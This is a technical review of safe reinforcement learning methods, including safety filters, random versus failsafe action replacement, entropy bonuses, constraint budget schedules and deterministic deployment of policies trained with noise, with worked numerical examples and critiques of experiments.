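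An agent that starts with a phase of pure exploration may perform arbitrarily badly during that phase, and may learn about regions that are irrelevant to the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines exploration with learning the task. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a safe but cautious "prior" policy, which can come from a simulator or from old data. The agent uses this policy as a backup and as a starting point for improvement.

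At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and costs are not discounted. The agent can take an action with an estimated further cost of 3.5, but not one with 4.5. Part of that 4.5 is a margin for uncertainty. If more data reduce the estimate to 3.8, the agent may take that action on a later run.

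The agent trains its main policy in its learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. If that estimate is 4 and another safe route would yield 6, the agent learns to take the other route. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so a single objective covers reward, exploration and expansion.

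Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that its total regret over N episodes is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

Here Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from its data, and it also grows with N. The average loss per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires quite smooth dynamics. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise, well-calibrated uncertainty and a prior policy that meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start. Like ActSafe's guarantee, this one limits only the expected cost.

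In simulation, the agents started with policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics and continued learning under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each it matched or outperformed every other method that also stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems, neither of which guarantees safety during learning.

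In a test on real hardware, SOOPER made 60 control decisions per second for a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the reward of its prior policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

In an experiment where simulated runs no longer ended early, the agent didn't learn to avoid situations in which the prior policy had to take over, and it continued to incur high costs. In a navigation task with a small goal, agents couldn't learn their main policy from scratch within 200 episodes. Agents that started from a policy trained on a larger goal succeeded, and they learned faster when that policy was also the backup than when the backup simply braked.

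Wendl and colleagues also varied the bonus for uncertainty on the pole-balancing task. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little to expand the safe region. A large bonus made it explore too much and lose reward in the short term, though this mattered less as training continued. They didn't test random choice as a replacement for the bonus, but SOOPER already draws its actions from a random policy, so the results for a small bonus suggest that this randomness alone did not expand the safe region enough.

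## What do experiments with neural-network agents show?

Testing whether random choice among safe actions helps requires changing only the rule that picks the safe action, while keeping the task, safety test and learning algorithm the same. Comparing a safe agent with an unsafe one doesn't isolate the effect of that rule, because the two agents choose from different sets of actions.

Krasowski and colleagues narrowed 620 search results to 47 works with hard safety guarantees. They describe only a few direct comparisons between ways of enforcing safety, and just one between random and failsafe replacement. In that one, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) trained agents to manage an energy system. Both kinds of replacement started better than an unsafe agent, and failsafe replacement did better than random replacement. In Krasowski and colleagues' own benchmark, random replacement mostly did better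 than failsafe replacement.

### A pendulum and a quadrotor

The benchmark has two tasks: holding a pendulum upright, and keeping a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The researchers first computed a set of states that a known controller can always keep the system inside. The safety test permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in this set.

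The experiments used ten random seeds and five learning setups. Two setups used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. The other three used soft actor-critic (SAC); TD3, whose actor is deterministic; and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

None of the agents with a safety method violated the constraint. On the quadrotor, where the methods differed most, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking when averaged over all five setups. This appears to support choosing at random.

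But the rival methods had disadvantages unrelated to exploration. Projection moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, and Krasowski and colleagues noticed that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, there can be almost none left. A random substitute usually lies further inside the set. The continuous mask in this benchmark works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full action range. If the true safe set has another shape, the masked agent is limited to a smaller box.

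### Random against failsafe replacement

The appendix compares the two kinds of replacement directly. The table shows average scores on the quadrotor over 30 test episodes after training. The numbers in brackets are the share of steps on which the filter intervened. Scores nearer zero are better. The paper's reward formula gives only positive numbers, so the scores are probably rewards minus one, on a scale from −1 to 0.

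| Algorithm | Random, no penalty | Failsafe, no penalty | Random, with penalty | Failsafe, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (8%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.19 (1%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |

All these agents learn from the action they proposed. "With penalty" means the agent also loses reward whenever it proposes an unsafe action. The two rules gave almost the same results with DQN, where the replacement agents all scored between −0.05 and −0.07.

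Without the penalty, random replacement does best in three of the four rows and clearly worse in the other. Its average is about −0.22, compared with −0.27 for failsafe replacement and −0.28 for projection. So failsafe replacement did about as well as projection, and the success of "replacement" in the main comparison depended on the random rule.

With the penalty, the average lead of random replacement over failsafe replacement falls from 0.055 to 0.03. If the test episodes come from all ten training runs, every difference without the penalty is at least twice its standard error, but only the small difference for SAC meets that threshold with the penalty.

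### More exploration, or a better reason to be safe?

Random replacement could have performed best because it made the agents try more of the safe actions. Agents also learn to avoid unsafe proposals when the replacements are random, because these are usually worse than an agent's own best safe action. They have little reason to stop making unsafe proposals when a competent failsafe controller chooses the replacements.

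The results for discrete PPO fit this second explanation. With failsafe replacement, the trained agent still relied on the filter for 41% of its steps. A penalty reduced this to 1% and raised the score from −0.34 to −0.19, although it did not make the substitute actions more varied. This agent also has an extra reason to depend on the filter, because the failsafe controller can use actions between the discrete ones, and the agent can get those only by proposing something unsafe.

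Results for continuous PPO support the same conclusion. With random replacement, the penalty cut interventions from 23% to 10%, so the trained agent took fewer random actions, and its score improved from −0.39 to −0.28.

TD3 fits this pattern less well. Random replacement scored higher than failsafe replacement, even though the filter intervened more often with random replacement. Since TD3's actor is deterministic, the random substitutes may have supplied variety that the agent otherwise lacked. But masking, which adds no random draws of its own, scored −0.16, better than either kind of replacement.

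All five algorithms explore at random even without the filter. PPO and SAC draw their actions from a random policy. DQN used ε-greedy selection, with ε falling from 0.137 to 0.004 over the first 10,000 of 200,000 steps, so about 1,500 of its training actions (0.7%) were drawn at random. DQN's replacement agents still scored better than any agent in the table. Hovering at a fixed point apparently doesn't need much random exploration, at least for this algorithm.

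Whether the agent learned from the proposed action or the executed one could matter more than how the replacement was chosen. When discrete PPO with random replacement recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one, its score fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened on 82% of steps. That drop of 0.29 is larger than the 0.21 gap between PPO's random and failsafe versions. SAC and TD3, which can learn from actions that their policy didn't choose, hardly changed.

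Krasowski and colleagues argue that random replacement encourages exploration, but they measured rewards, interventions and violations rather than the variety of safe actions tried. The entropy of the executed actions would measure exploration more directly. In the earlier example with three safe actions, A, B and C, it is 1.03 under random replacement, 0.64 under masking and 0.36 when the filter always substitutes A. Researchers could calculate it at each stage of training and check whether the agents that explored more ended up with better policies. Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear how much the replacement rule matters, especially on harder tasks.

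### Better masks and the problem of tuning

Stolz and colleagues removed the main handicap of the continuous mask, so that it works with any convex safe set whose centre and edge the designer can compute. They tested their three masks with PPO on four simulated tasks:

- an agent that has to reach a goal without colliding
- a quadrotor moving in two dimensions
- a quadrotor moving in three dimensions
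- a walking robot with a limit on the power supply to its motors

The first three tasks permit only safe actions. The fourth limits actions in the same way in every state, and this limit has more to do with the robot's hardware than with preventing accidents.

All three masks led to higher final rewards and faster learning than ordinary PPO without a mask. This supports restricting the agent to useful actions, but not any particular way of choosing among them. The more relevant comparison for that question is with the experiment's other baseline, an agent that replaced every forbidden action with a uniformly random permitted one. The experiment had no projection agent, so the older benchmark's three-way comparison can't be repeated here.

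Better results from a mask than from random replacement would also be poor evidence of wider exploration. The ray mask shrinks the range of proposals to fit the safe set. In the earlier cart example, it divides distances from the centre by three, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is reduced to 0.1. The masked cart therefore tries speeds close to its current choice, while random replacement spreads some of them over the whole safe interval. If the mask does better, finer control is at least as likely a reason as better exploration. Stolz and colleagues infer that their agents explore more efficiently from the rewards and the speed of learning.

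Tuning makes such results harder to interpret. Stolz and colleagues ran 50 trials for each mask on each task to find good hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. If 50 combinations of settings were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would still be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. New runs with the chosen settings remove this inflation, but the comparison is still unfair if a rival method had fewer trials to find settings that suit it.

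Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared shields with methods that optimise reward under a cost limit. Either could be effective, depending on the environment and task, and the choice of hyperparameters could greatly affect the balance between performance and safety. A difference in results between two rules for choosing safe actions may therefore come partly from how much each was tuned.

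### Training with the filter switched on

An agent can improve a good deal without any change to the rule that picks its safe actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied a projection filter, which makes the smallest correction needed to keep a quadrotor safe. If designers add such a filter only after training, the controller and the filter may repeatedly counteract each other, causing jerky flight known as chattering.

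The researchers made three changes to training:

1. The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well as afterwards.
2. The agent pays a penalty for each correction.
3. Every training run starts in a state from which the filter can guarantee safety. The program draws a random starting state, checks whether the filter can find a safe plan from there, and draws again if it can't.

The penalty is the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, multiplied by a weight α, much like the term that Walter and colleagues add to the actor's loss. For the delivery cart, the penalty for exceeding the speed limit by 0.3 metres per second is 36 times as large as for exceeding it by 0.05. A constant penalty, like the one in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, is the same for both. Penalising the squared size of the correction worked best in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues'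 experiments.

The changes were tested in simulation and on a small real quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. Agents trained with them needed less experience, didn't violate the constraints in training, and performed better and chattered less with the filter on. In one real flight, a PPO controller trained without the filter or any penalty for violations followed its path poorly once the filter was active. A controller trained with the filter and α = 1 flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

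The safe resets may contribute to the gains independently of how the agent picks actions. An ordinary training run may begin in a state that meets the constraints at first but where no action can prevent a later violation. Such runs teach the agent little about flying safely. Redrawing the starting state until one passes removes these runs but still spreads the rest over the safe region, so the agent sees varied situations even if its actions vary little. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the agent's focus on safe states. They examined performance, sample efficiency, safety and chattering, none of which shows how widely the agent explored within the safe region.

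### An entropy bonus and a guardian

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate exploration from safety in *GUARDIAN*. Their agent learns from a fixed set of old data and from new experience at the same time. A learner proposes actions without restriction, and a "guardian" replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. An entropy bonus rewards the learner for keeping its policy random.

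Ideally, the bonus would reward only variety among permitted actions. When calculating the bonus, the method masks forbidden actions only in its estimate of the next state's value. The learner's own update uses the unrestricted policy. Suppose a game offers four moves and only one is permitted. A learner that spreads its probability evenly over all four has an entropy of 1.39 and receives the bonus for it, even though the guardian executes the same move every time.

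The formula for the value estimate also has a puzzling sign:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{safe}}}[Q(s',a')] - \alpha H(\pi_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the masked policy, H its entropy and α the weight of the entropy bonus. Elsewhere the paper adds this bonus, as is usual, but the printed formula subtracts it. Suppose two permitted actions are each worth 10, the policy picks them equally often, and α = 0.2. Adding the bonus values the state at 10.14, while subtracting it gives 9.86 and so discourages variety. This may be a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, its value estimates worked against the exploration the method is meant to preserve.

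Cai and colleagues tested the agent on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of new experience per game. It reached an average normalised score of 3.02, which they report as 45% above earlier methods that combine old and new data. If they normalised in the usual way, a random player scores 0 and a human 1. The agent scored 562 points in Breakout, compared with 2 for a random player and 30 for a human, so its normalised score for that game would be about 20, which would account for about a quarter of the overall average.

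The agent didn't score highest in every game. In Hero it scored 7,426, while a method that learns only from old data scored 17,645. Besides the guardian, the agent differs from RLPD, the most similar method, in how it trains. It starts on short, dense sequences and moves to longer ones later, and it gradually changes the mix of old and new data. The overall score doesn't show how much each change contributed. It is also unclear what "nearest permitted action" means in Atari, where moves are joystick and button commands. The result supports the full method on these games, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing randomly within a safe set.

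### Do safe agents just stand still?

A common worry is that a safety constraint makes agents too cautious. Doing nothing is often safest for a robot, but it keeps the robot from learning anything new. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious safety test could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

Their own benchmark can't show whether this happens, because both tasks require holding still at the target. Navigation tasks are a better test, because a robot that stays where it is never reaches its goal. In the Safety Gymnasium experiment by Oh and colleagues, agents trained behind either of two safety filters got returns at least as high on the Goal task as an agent without a filter, so the filters did not make the robot overly cautious. Returns were nearly identical for the two filters.

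A low return alone doesn't show that an agent is timid either. In the same experiment, constrained policy optimisation, which works with a cost budget, earned much less on the Goal task than the filtered agents did with the same amount of training, but slow learning could also explain that gap. To identify a timid agent, researchers need to see a low return together with few violations and little movement.

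An agent that is penalized for accidents can nevertheless get stuck in a policy of standing still. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses c whenever it hits an obstacle. Before training, it reaches the goal in 5% of attempts and hits an obstacle in 50%. After training, the figures would be 90% and 5%.

| | Value of an attempt | Highest price at which moving pays |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained robot | 0.5 − 0.5c | 1 |
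| Trained robot | 9 − 0.05c | 180 |

When the penalty for moving is 2, the untrained robot does best by staying still, although the trained one would score 8.9 per attempt. If the robot stops moving, it never gets the practice it needs. An occasional random step doesn't solve this, because it produces another clumsy attempt, which on average loses more reward than it gains. Moving becomes worthwhile only after the robot has used such attempts to learn to steer.

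Sauer describes this sensitivity as a general weakness of putting safety into the reward. The agent may be too cautious to solve the task if the penalties are too large, or may ignore safety if they are too small. Timid behaviour in an experiment can therefore result from a badly chosen penalty rather than from safety constraints as such.

### Changing the safety budget during training

The example suggests keeping the penalty for accidents low while the robot is clumsy and raising it later. With a cost budget, the designer would start with a loose limit and tighten it. This only makes sense where early accidents do no serious damage, as in a simulator.

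Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, do the reverse with Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and loosens it towards the final limit. They mainly want to reduce violations during training, having observed that agents with lower budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost. They suspect that an agent under a strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. If the first budget were too strict for the task, however, the agent could satisfy it only by abandoning the goal. Sootla and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the agent can solve the task under every budget in the schedule.

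Simmer also includes the agent's remaining budget in the state. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 units and can reach the same square by two routes, one using 2 units and the other 8. A shortcut from that square uses another 5, so the robot can take it only if it came by the first route. A policy based only on the square would have to treat both cases alike.

One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a controller like those in thermostats and engines. After each round k of training, it compares the measured cost $c_k$ with a reference value $d^{\text{ref}}_k$ that rises according to a schedule:

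$$e_k = d^{\text{ref}}_k - c_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{i \le k} e_i,\ -\delta,\ \delta\Big)$$

The constants $K_p$ and $K_i$ set how strongly the budget reacts to the latest error and to the sum of recent ones, and δ limits the change per round. Suppose the reference is 10, $K_p$ is 0.5, $K_i$ is 0 and δ is 1. If the agent's cost was 14, the formula gives a cut of 2, which δ limits to 1. If the cost was 9, the budget rises by 0.5.

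The other version learns the adjustments by Q-learning. It can lower, keep or raise the budget, and it gets the highest reward for lowering it after an unsafe round and for raising it after a very safe one. It sometimes picks an adjustment at random, so here random choice explores budgets instead of actions. (The printed rule takes the greedy adjustment with probability ε and a random one otherwise, the reverse of the usual convention.)

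Sootla and colleagues tested Simmer on a pendulum, on a navigation task with a large hazard in front of the goal, and on standard Safety Gym tasks. They report fewer violations during training, for limits that must hold on every run and for limits on average cost. With average limits, Simmer could also make training more stable and improve performance, and it matched or exceeded the best known results in some Safety Gym environments. They also compared Simmer with agents that see the remaining budget but train with a fixed limit. This control is useful because knowing the remaining budget could improve an agent even without a schedule.

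Simmer doesn't eliminate violations. Sootla and colleagues consider eliminating them next to impossible for an agent that starts with no model and no safe policy. The later method SOOPER, which does start with a safe policy, also becomes less strict as it learns, but only because its uncertainty about future costs shrinks while its budget stays the same.

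## Should the final policy still be random?

An agent that explores at random during training doesn't have to act at random afterwards. The search by Makarova and Abbas, for example, returns a deterministic policy whatever ε it uses. Whether the final policy should be random depends mainly on the constraint. A budget on expected cost can make a random policy the best one, but if the constraint is a fixed set of safe actions in each state, the agent has no reason to randomise once it knows their values.

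### A budget that calls for a coin toss

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions, and its expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The first action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has neither. Always choosing the first action exceeds the limit, and always choosing the second gives no reward. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5, which is exactly the limit.

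Discounted problems need little randomness of this kind. With M budgets, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. This follows from the linear program for the CMDP, which has one equation for each of the S states and one inequality for each budget, and so has an optimal solution with at most S + M positive variables. Each variable is the share of time the agent spends on one action in one state. Every state the agent visits has at least one positive variable, so at most M are left for extra actions.

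This bound can fail for long-run averages. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that monitors two regions. From the centre it must move to region 1 or region 2, and from either region it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two moves by coin toss in all three places is optimal, and any optimal policy without memory has to randomise in all three, although there are only two constraints. If the agent always left region 1 at once, it could spend a third of its time there only by going there from the centre every time, and it would never visit region 2.

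A policy with memory can follow a fixed cycle instead of choosing at random. Repeating "centre, 1, 1, centre, 2, 2" spends exactly a third of the time in each place.

How the agent randomises also matters, even among policies with the same expected cost. Suppose it faces the two-action decision 100 times per run and has an expected-cost budget of 50. If it tosses a coin once at the start of each run and sticks to the result, half of its runs cost 100 and the others cost nothing. If it tosses a coin for every decision, about 96% of runs cost between 40 and 60. If it alternates between the actions, every run costs 50. All three policies earn 50 on average and meet the budget, but only the last keeps every run within a cap of 50.

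### Why the price on cost never settles

As mentioned earlier, an algorithm that adjusts a price λ per unit of cost can keep alternating between two policies. In the two-action problem the costly action is worth 1 − λ and the other 0, so a greedy learner takes the costly action when λ is below 1 and the free one when it is above. After each round, the algorithm adjusts the price according to the cost c:

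$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - 0.5)\big)$$

With a step size η of 0.1 and a Lagrange multiplier of 0.98, the learner takes the costly action and the multiplier rises to 1.03. The learner then takes the zero-cost action, the multiplier falls back to 0.98, and the cycle repeats. Average reward and average cost are both 0.5, as they should be, but stopping the algorithm at any point gives one of the two deterministic policies.

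Knowing the right value of λ isn't enough to determine the policy. At λ = 1 both actions are worth 0, so every policy maximises the λ-adjusted reward, from "never" to "always". The coin toss is one of them, but it scores no better than the rest. The monitoring problem has the same difficulty. If both regions carry a weight below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can in the centre. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies score equally.

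*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by adding the weight on each requirement (its Lagrange multiplier) to the state. During training, the agent learns the best response to many different weights. In use, it keeps updating each weight, raising it after a block of steps in which the agent fell short of the requirement and lowering it after a block in which the agent did more than required. The weight therefore tracks how far behind the agent is, and the agent switches between policies to catch up.

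The paper proves that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is at most

$$\eta\, B^2 / 2$$

below the best possible. Here B limits how far the signal for a requirement can be from its target in a single step. In the two-action problem B is 0.5, so a step size of 0.1 costs at most 0.0125. The proof assumes that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's performance.

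In a simulation of the monitoring problem, the agent's probability of staying in region 1 jumped between 0 and 1, but on average it spent a third of its time there. A standard primal-dual method, which changes the policy gradually along with the multiplier (the weight on a requirement), also met the requirements on average but reacted late. In one cycle, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 training runs, and the policy switched only after about 390,000. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met those requirements.

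The guarantee doesn't cover short runs, in which the agent may not have time to make up for a violation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state, and contrasts its approach with Sootla and colleagues' method. They want every run to stay within its budget, so their reward drops to minus infinity once the agent has used it up. The newer method keeps the penalty bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on regret and constraint violation.

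Another remedy makes the price itself settle. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a term that penalises high prices:

$$-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\lambda^2$$

The best Lagrange multiplier then equals the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, divided by ω. With ω = 0.05, the two-action problem now has a unique solution, which is to take the costly action 55% of the time. This exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier is exactly 1. The paper suggests training with a tighter limit to compensate, and here a limit of 0.45 would result in choosing each action half the time. A smaller ω reduces the error but slows learning.

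### Noise after the safety check

If each state has a fixed set of safe actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, by the Bellman argument given earlier, so randomness in the final policy brings no extra reward. It can also cause accidents if it is added after the safety check rather than before.

Imagine that a filter limits the delivery cart to 1 metre per second, and that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the speed after the filter has approved it. If the filter approves 1.0, the cart exceeds the limit half of the time. To prevent this, the designer has to leave a margin, and the margin grows with the length of the run because the risk accumulates:

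| Chance of a violation per step | Margin in standard deviations | Highest speed to approve | Chance of at least one violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.77 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.69 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.63 | 1.0% |

A risk of one in a thousand per step leads to a violation in almost one run in ten. Reducing that to one run in a hundred means driving at 0.63 instead of 1.0, though halving the noise would halve that margin.

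The table assumes that the agent draws new noise at every step. If it instead draws noise once per run and reuses it at every step, the risk accumulates much less, because a run that starts with harmless noise may stay harmless to the end.

If the certification is correct and the agent executes exactly the action it picks, choosing at random from the certified set adds no violations of a state-wise constraint. Randomness can still reduce reward. On a path where the agent must choose correctly between two safe actions ten times in a row, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 succeeds only about 60% of the time, even if it has learned the values perfectly.

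PI-SRL, García and Fernández's method, starts from a safe but mediocre controller. It also adds noise without first checking the consequences, so more noise can lead to both more discoveries and more damage. It stores what it learns as a list of cases, each with a state, an action and a value. In a new state, the agent finds the nearest case and, if it is close enough, repeats its action. This stored policy is deterministic, so the designer can turn the noise off after training and keep the better routes.

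### When the objective rewards randomness

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows with a small example that the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC) and similar methods can distort the final policy even if learning works perfectly.

The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and zero or a positive number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and gets a reward of 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever number it picks. The best policy is to go to the good state and then pick a number near zero.

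For a uniform choice over an interval, entropy is the logarithm of the interval's width. In the good state the agent must choose from an interval of width 0.2, so its entropy is about −1.61. In the bad state it can use the full width of 2, so its entropy is 0.69. This difference of 2.30 exceeds the reward difference of 2. With a bonus of 1 per unit of entropy and a discount factor of 0.99, going to the good state is worth −0.603 and going to the bad state is worth −0.304. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, which ran without an entropy bonus, learned the correct policy. If the bonus were below about 0.87 per unit of entropy, going to the good state would be worth more under SAC's objective.

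Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any decision problem with continuous actions, adding certain states leaves the best ordinary policy unchanged but makes the best policy under the bonus as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The harm therefore has no general limit, though the proof doesn't show that it is common.

A safety filter could create a similar contrast if the bonus counts only permitted actions. The policy's entropy is 0 in a narrow passage with one safe action and up to 1.39 in an open area with four. At a weight of 0.2, the bonus is up to about 0.28 higher per step in the open area. Over 100 undiscounted steps, the difference can reach about 28, so an agent might stay in the open area instead of crossing the passage for a reward of 10. Zhang and colleagues did not use a safety filter in their experiments.

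In a comparison on six control tasks, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly a simplified quadrotor, where it set only the thrust and the pitch, but failed when it had to control all four rotors. It did better than PPO on the other three tasks. In one, the agent had to get around a wall to reach its goal. Approaching the wall earned reward at first, so PPO headed for it, explored less and less, and got stuck in front of it. SAC got around the wall because of its entropy bonus.

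To test whether the bonus was responsible for SAC's failures, the researchers trained two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without. Their modified agent, SAC-AdaEnt, ignores the bonus in states where the two estimates differ too much. The table gives average returns with standard deviations, and higher is better:

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper (a one-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
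| SAC, fixed bonus | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically tuned bonus | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modified agent did better on the two tasks where the bonus seemed harmful, and it still got around the wall. But if each average covers five training runs, the gain over the fixed bonus is about 1.5 standard errors for the vehicle and 2 for the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a test of their explanation, because comparing the two estimates properly becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

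### Limiting randomness over a whole run

Newer versions of SAC adjust the weight of the bonus automatically to keep the policy's entropy per step near a fixed target. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, object that this demands the same amount of randomness in every situation. They set a target for the discounted total over the run instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big] = H_{\text{budget}}$$

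An agent can then act almost deterministically where precision matters and more randomly elsewhere. It also learns separate estimates for future reward and future entropy, so changing the weight of the entropy bonus no longer disturbs the reward estimate.

The researchers added these changes to DSAC-T, a recent relative of SAC, and tested the result on eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each. It matched or beat seven established algorithms on all eight. On the hardest task, where a humanoid robot has to run without falling, they added the changes one at a time:

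| Version | Return on the humanoid task |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T | 10,829 |
| with a much lower entropy target | 11,455 |
| and separate estimates | 11,786 |
| and a target for the whole run | 12,542 |

More than a third of the improvement thus came from simply asking for less randomness. Reducing the budget in steps raised the return from 11,382 to 12,118 and then 12,542, but a further reduction lowered it to 11,747.

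Zhan and colleagues prove that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on the return. A higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher return, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. The scores average the best results from the last tenth of training, which inflates them for any algorithm whose performance fluctuates. None of the tasks had a safety constraint, although the humanoid's run ends if it falls over, which works somewhat like one.

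### Training with noise and then switching it off

Designers often train a random policy and then deploy a deterministic version of it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that they do this because random controllers typically don't meet the standards for reliability, safety and traceability in applications such as driving and industrial plants.

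The training policy can be modeled as a deterministic policy plus zero-mean noise. The noise can change each action, or it can change the policy's parameters once at the start of each run. With little noise, the agent trains on nearly the same problem it will face in use, but learning can slow severely and get stuck in bad local optima. With more noise, the agent learns faster, but the policy it improves differs more from the deterministic one it will use.

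A budget makes this difference a matter of safety. Suppose that a change of one unit in the parameters changes the expected cost by at most L. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters, the expected costs with and without noise differ by at most

$$L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

With L = 2, σ = 0.01 and 100 parameters, this is 0.2. A policy that just meets its budget during training could therefore exceed it by up to 0.2 once the noise is removed.

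Removing noise can make a policy less safe. In the earlier example, the cart's load sways dangerously at speeds between 0.7 and 0.8. A training policy with an average speed of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is in that range 38% of the time, while its deterministic version is always in it. The designer therefore has to check the constraint again after switching the noise off.

The 2025 paper by Montenegro and colleagues extends the approach to problems with several budgets. It proves that, under certain conditions, the last policy from training converges to the best safe deterministic policy once the noise is switched off. For the noisy policy, the number of samples needed for an error of at most ε grows roughly like $\epsilon^{-6}$ in the worst case the theorem covers, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples. An earlier method, which learns a deterministic policy directly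 and explores only through chance events in the environment, has a rate of $\epsilon^{-18}$, so halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one, apart from a fixed error term. This condition assumes there are no bad local optima. The theorem therefore justifies switching the noise off at the end, but it does not show that noise gets a learner out of a bad local optimum.

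The approach also requires a deterministic policy that earns as much as the random one within the same budget. If the agent in the two-action problem had a continuous throttle instead, with reward and cost both equal to its setting, it could fix the throttle at 0.5 and earn as much as with the coin. If the throttle has only "on" and "off", a deterministic policy either exceeds the budget or earns nothing.

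### Ways to reduce randomness

A designer can also reduce randomness gradually. Consider three safe actions A, B and C with estimated values of 10, 9.9 and 2. The table shows how often an agent picks B or C under each rule, and how much reward it loses on average if the estimates are right:

| Rule | Picks B | Picks C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.27 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.027 |
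| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 45% | practically never | 0.045 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.05 | 12% | practically never | 0.012 |
| Greedy | never | never | 0 |

With a smaller ε, the agent might still discover that it has badly underrated C, but serious mistakes remain as frequent as harmless ones.

With a lower temperature, the policy still varies between A and B and avoids C, but it tries C so rarely that it will hardly ever detect an error in the estimate for C.

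Switching the noise off all at once at the end of training leaves exploration unchanged until then and removes all the loss the noise caused afterwards. However, the agent can then no longer discover anything by chance, which matters if the environment changes later. The designer also has no gradual transition in which to notice that the deterministic policy behaves differently from the noisy one.

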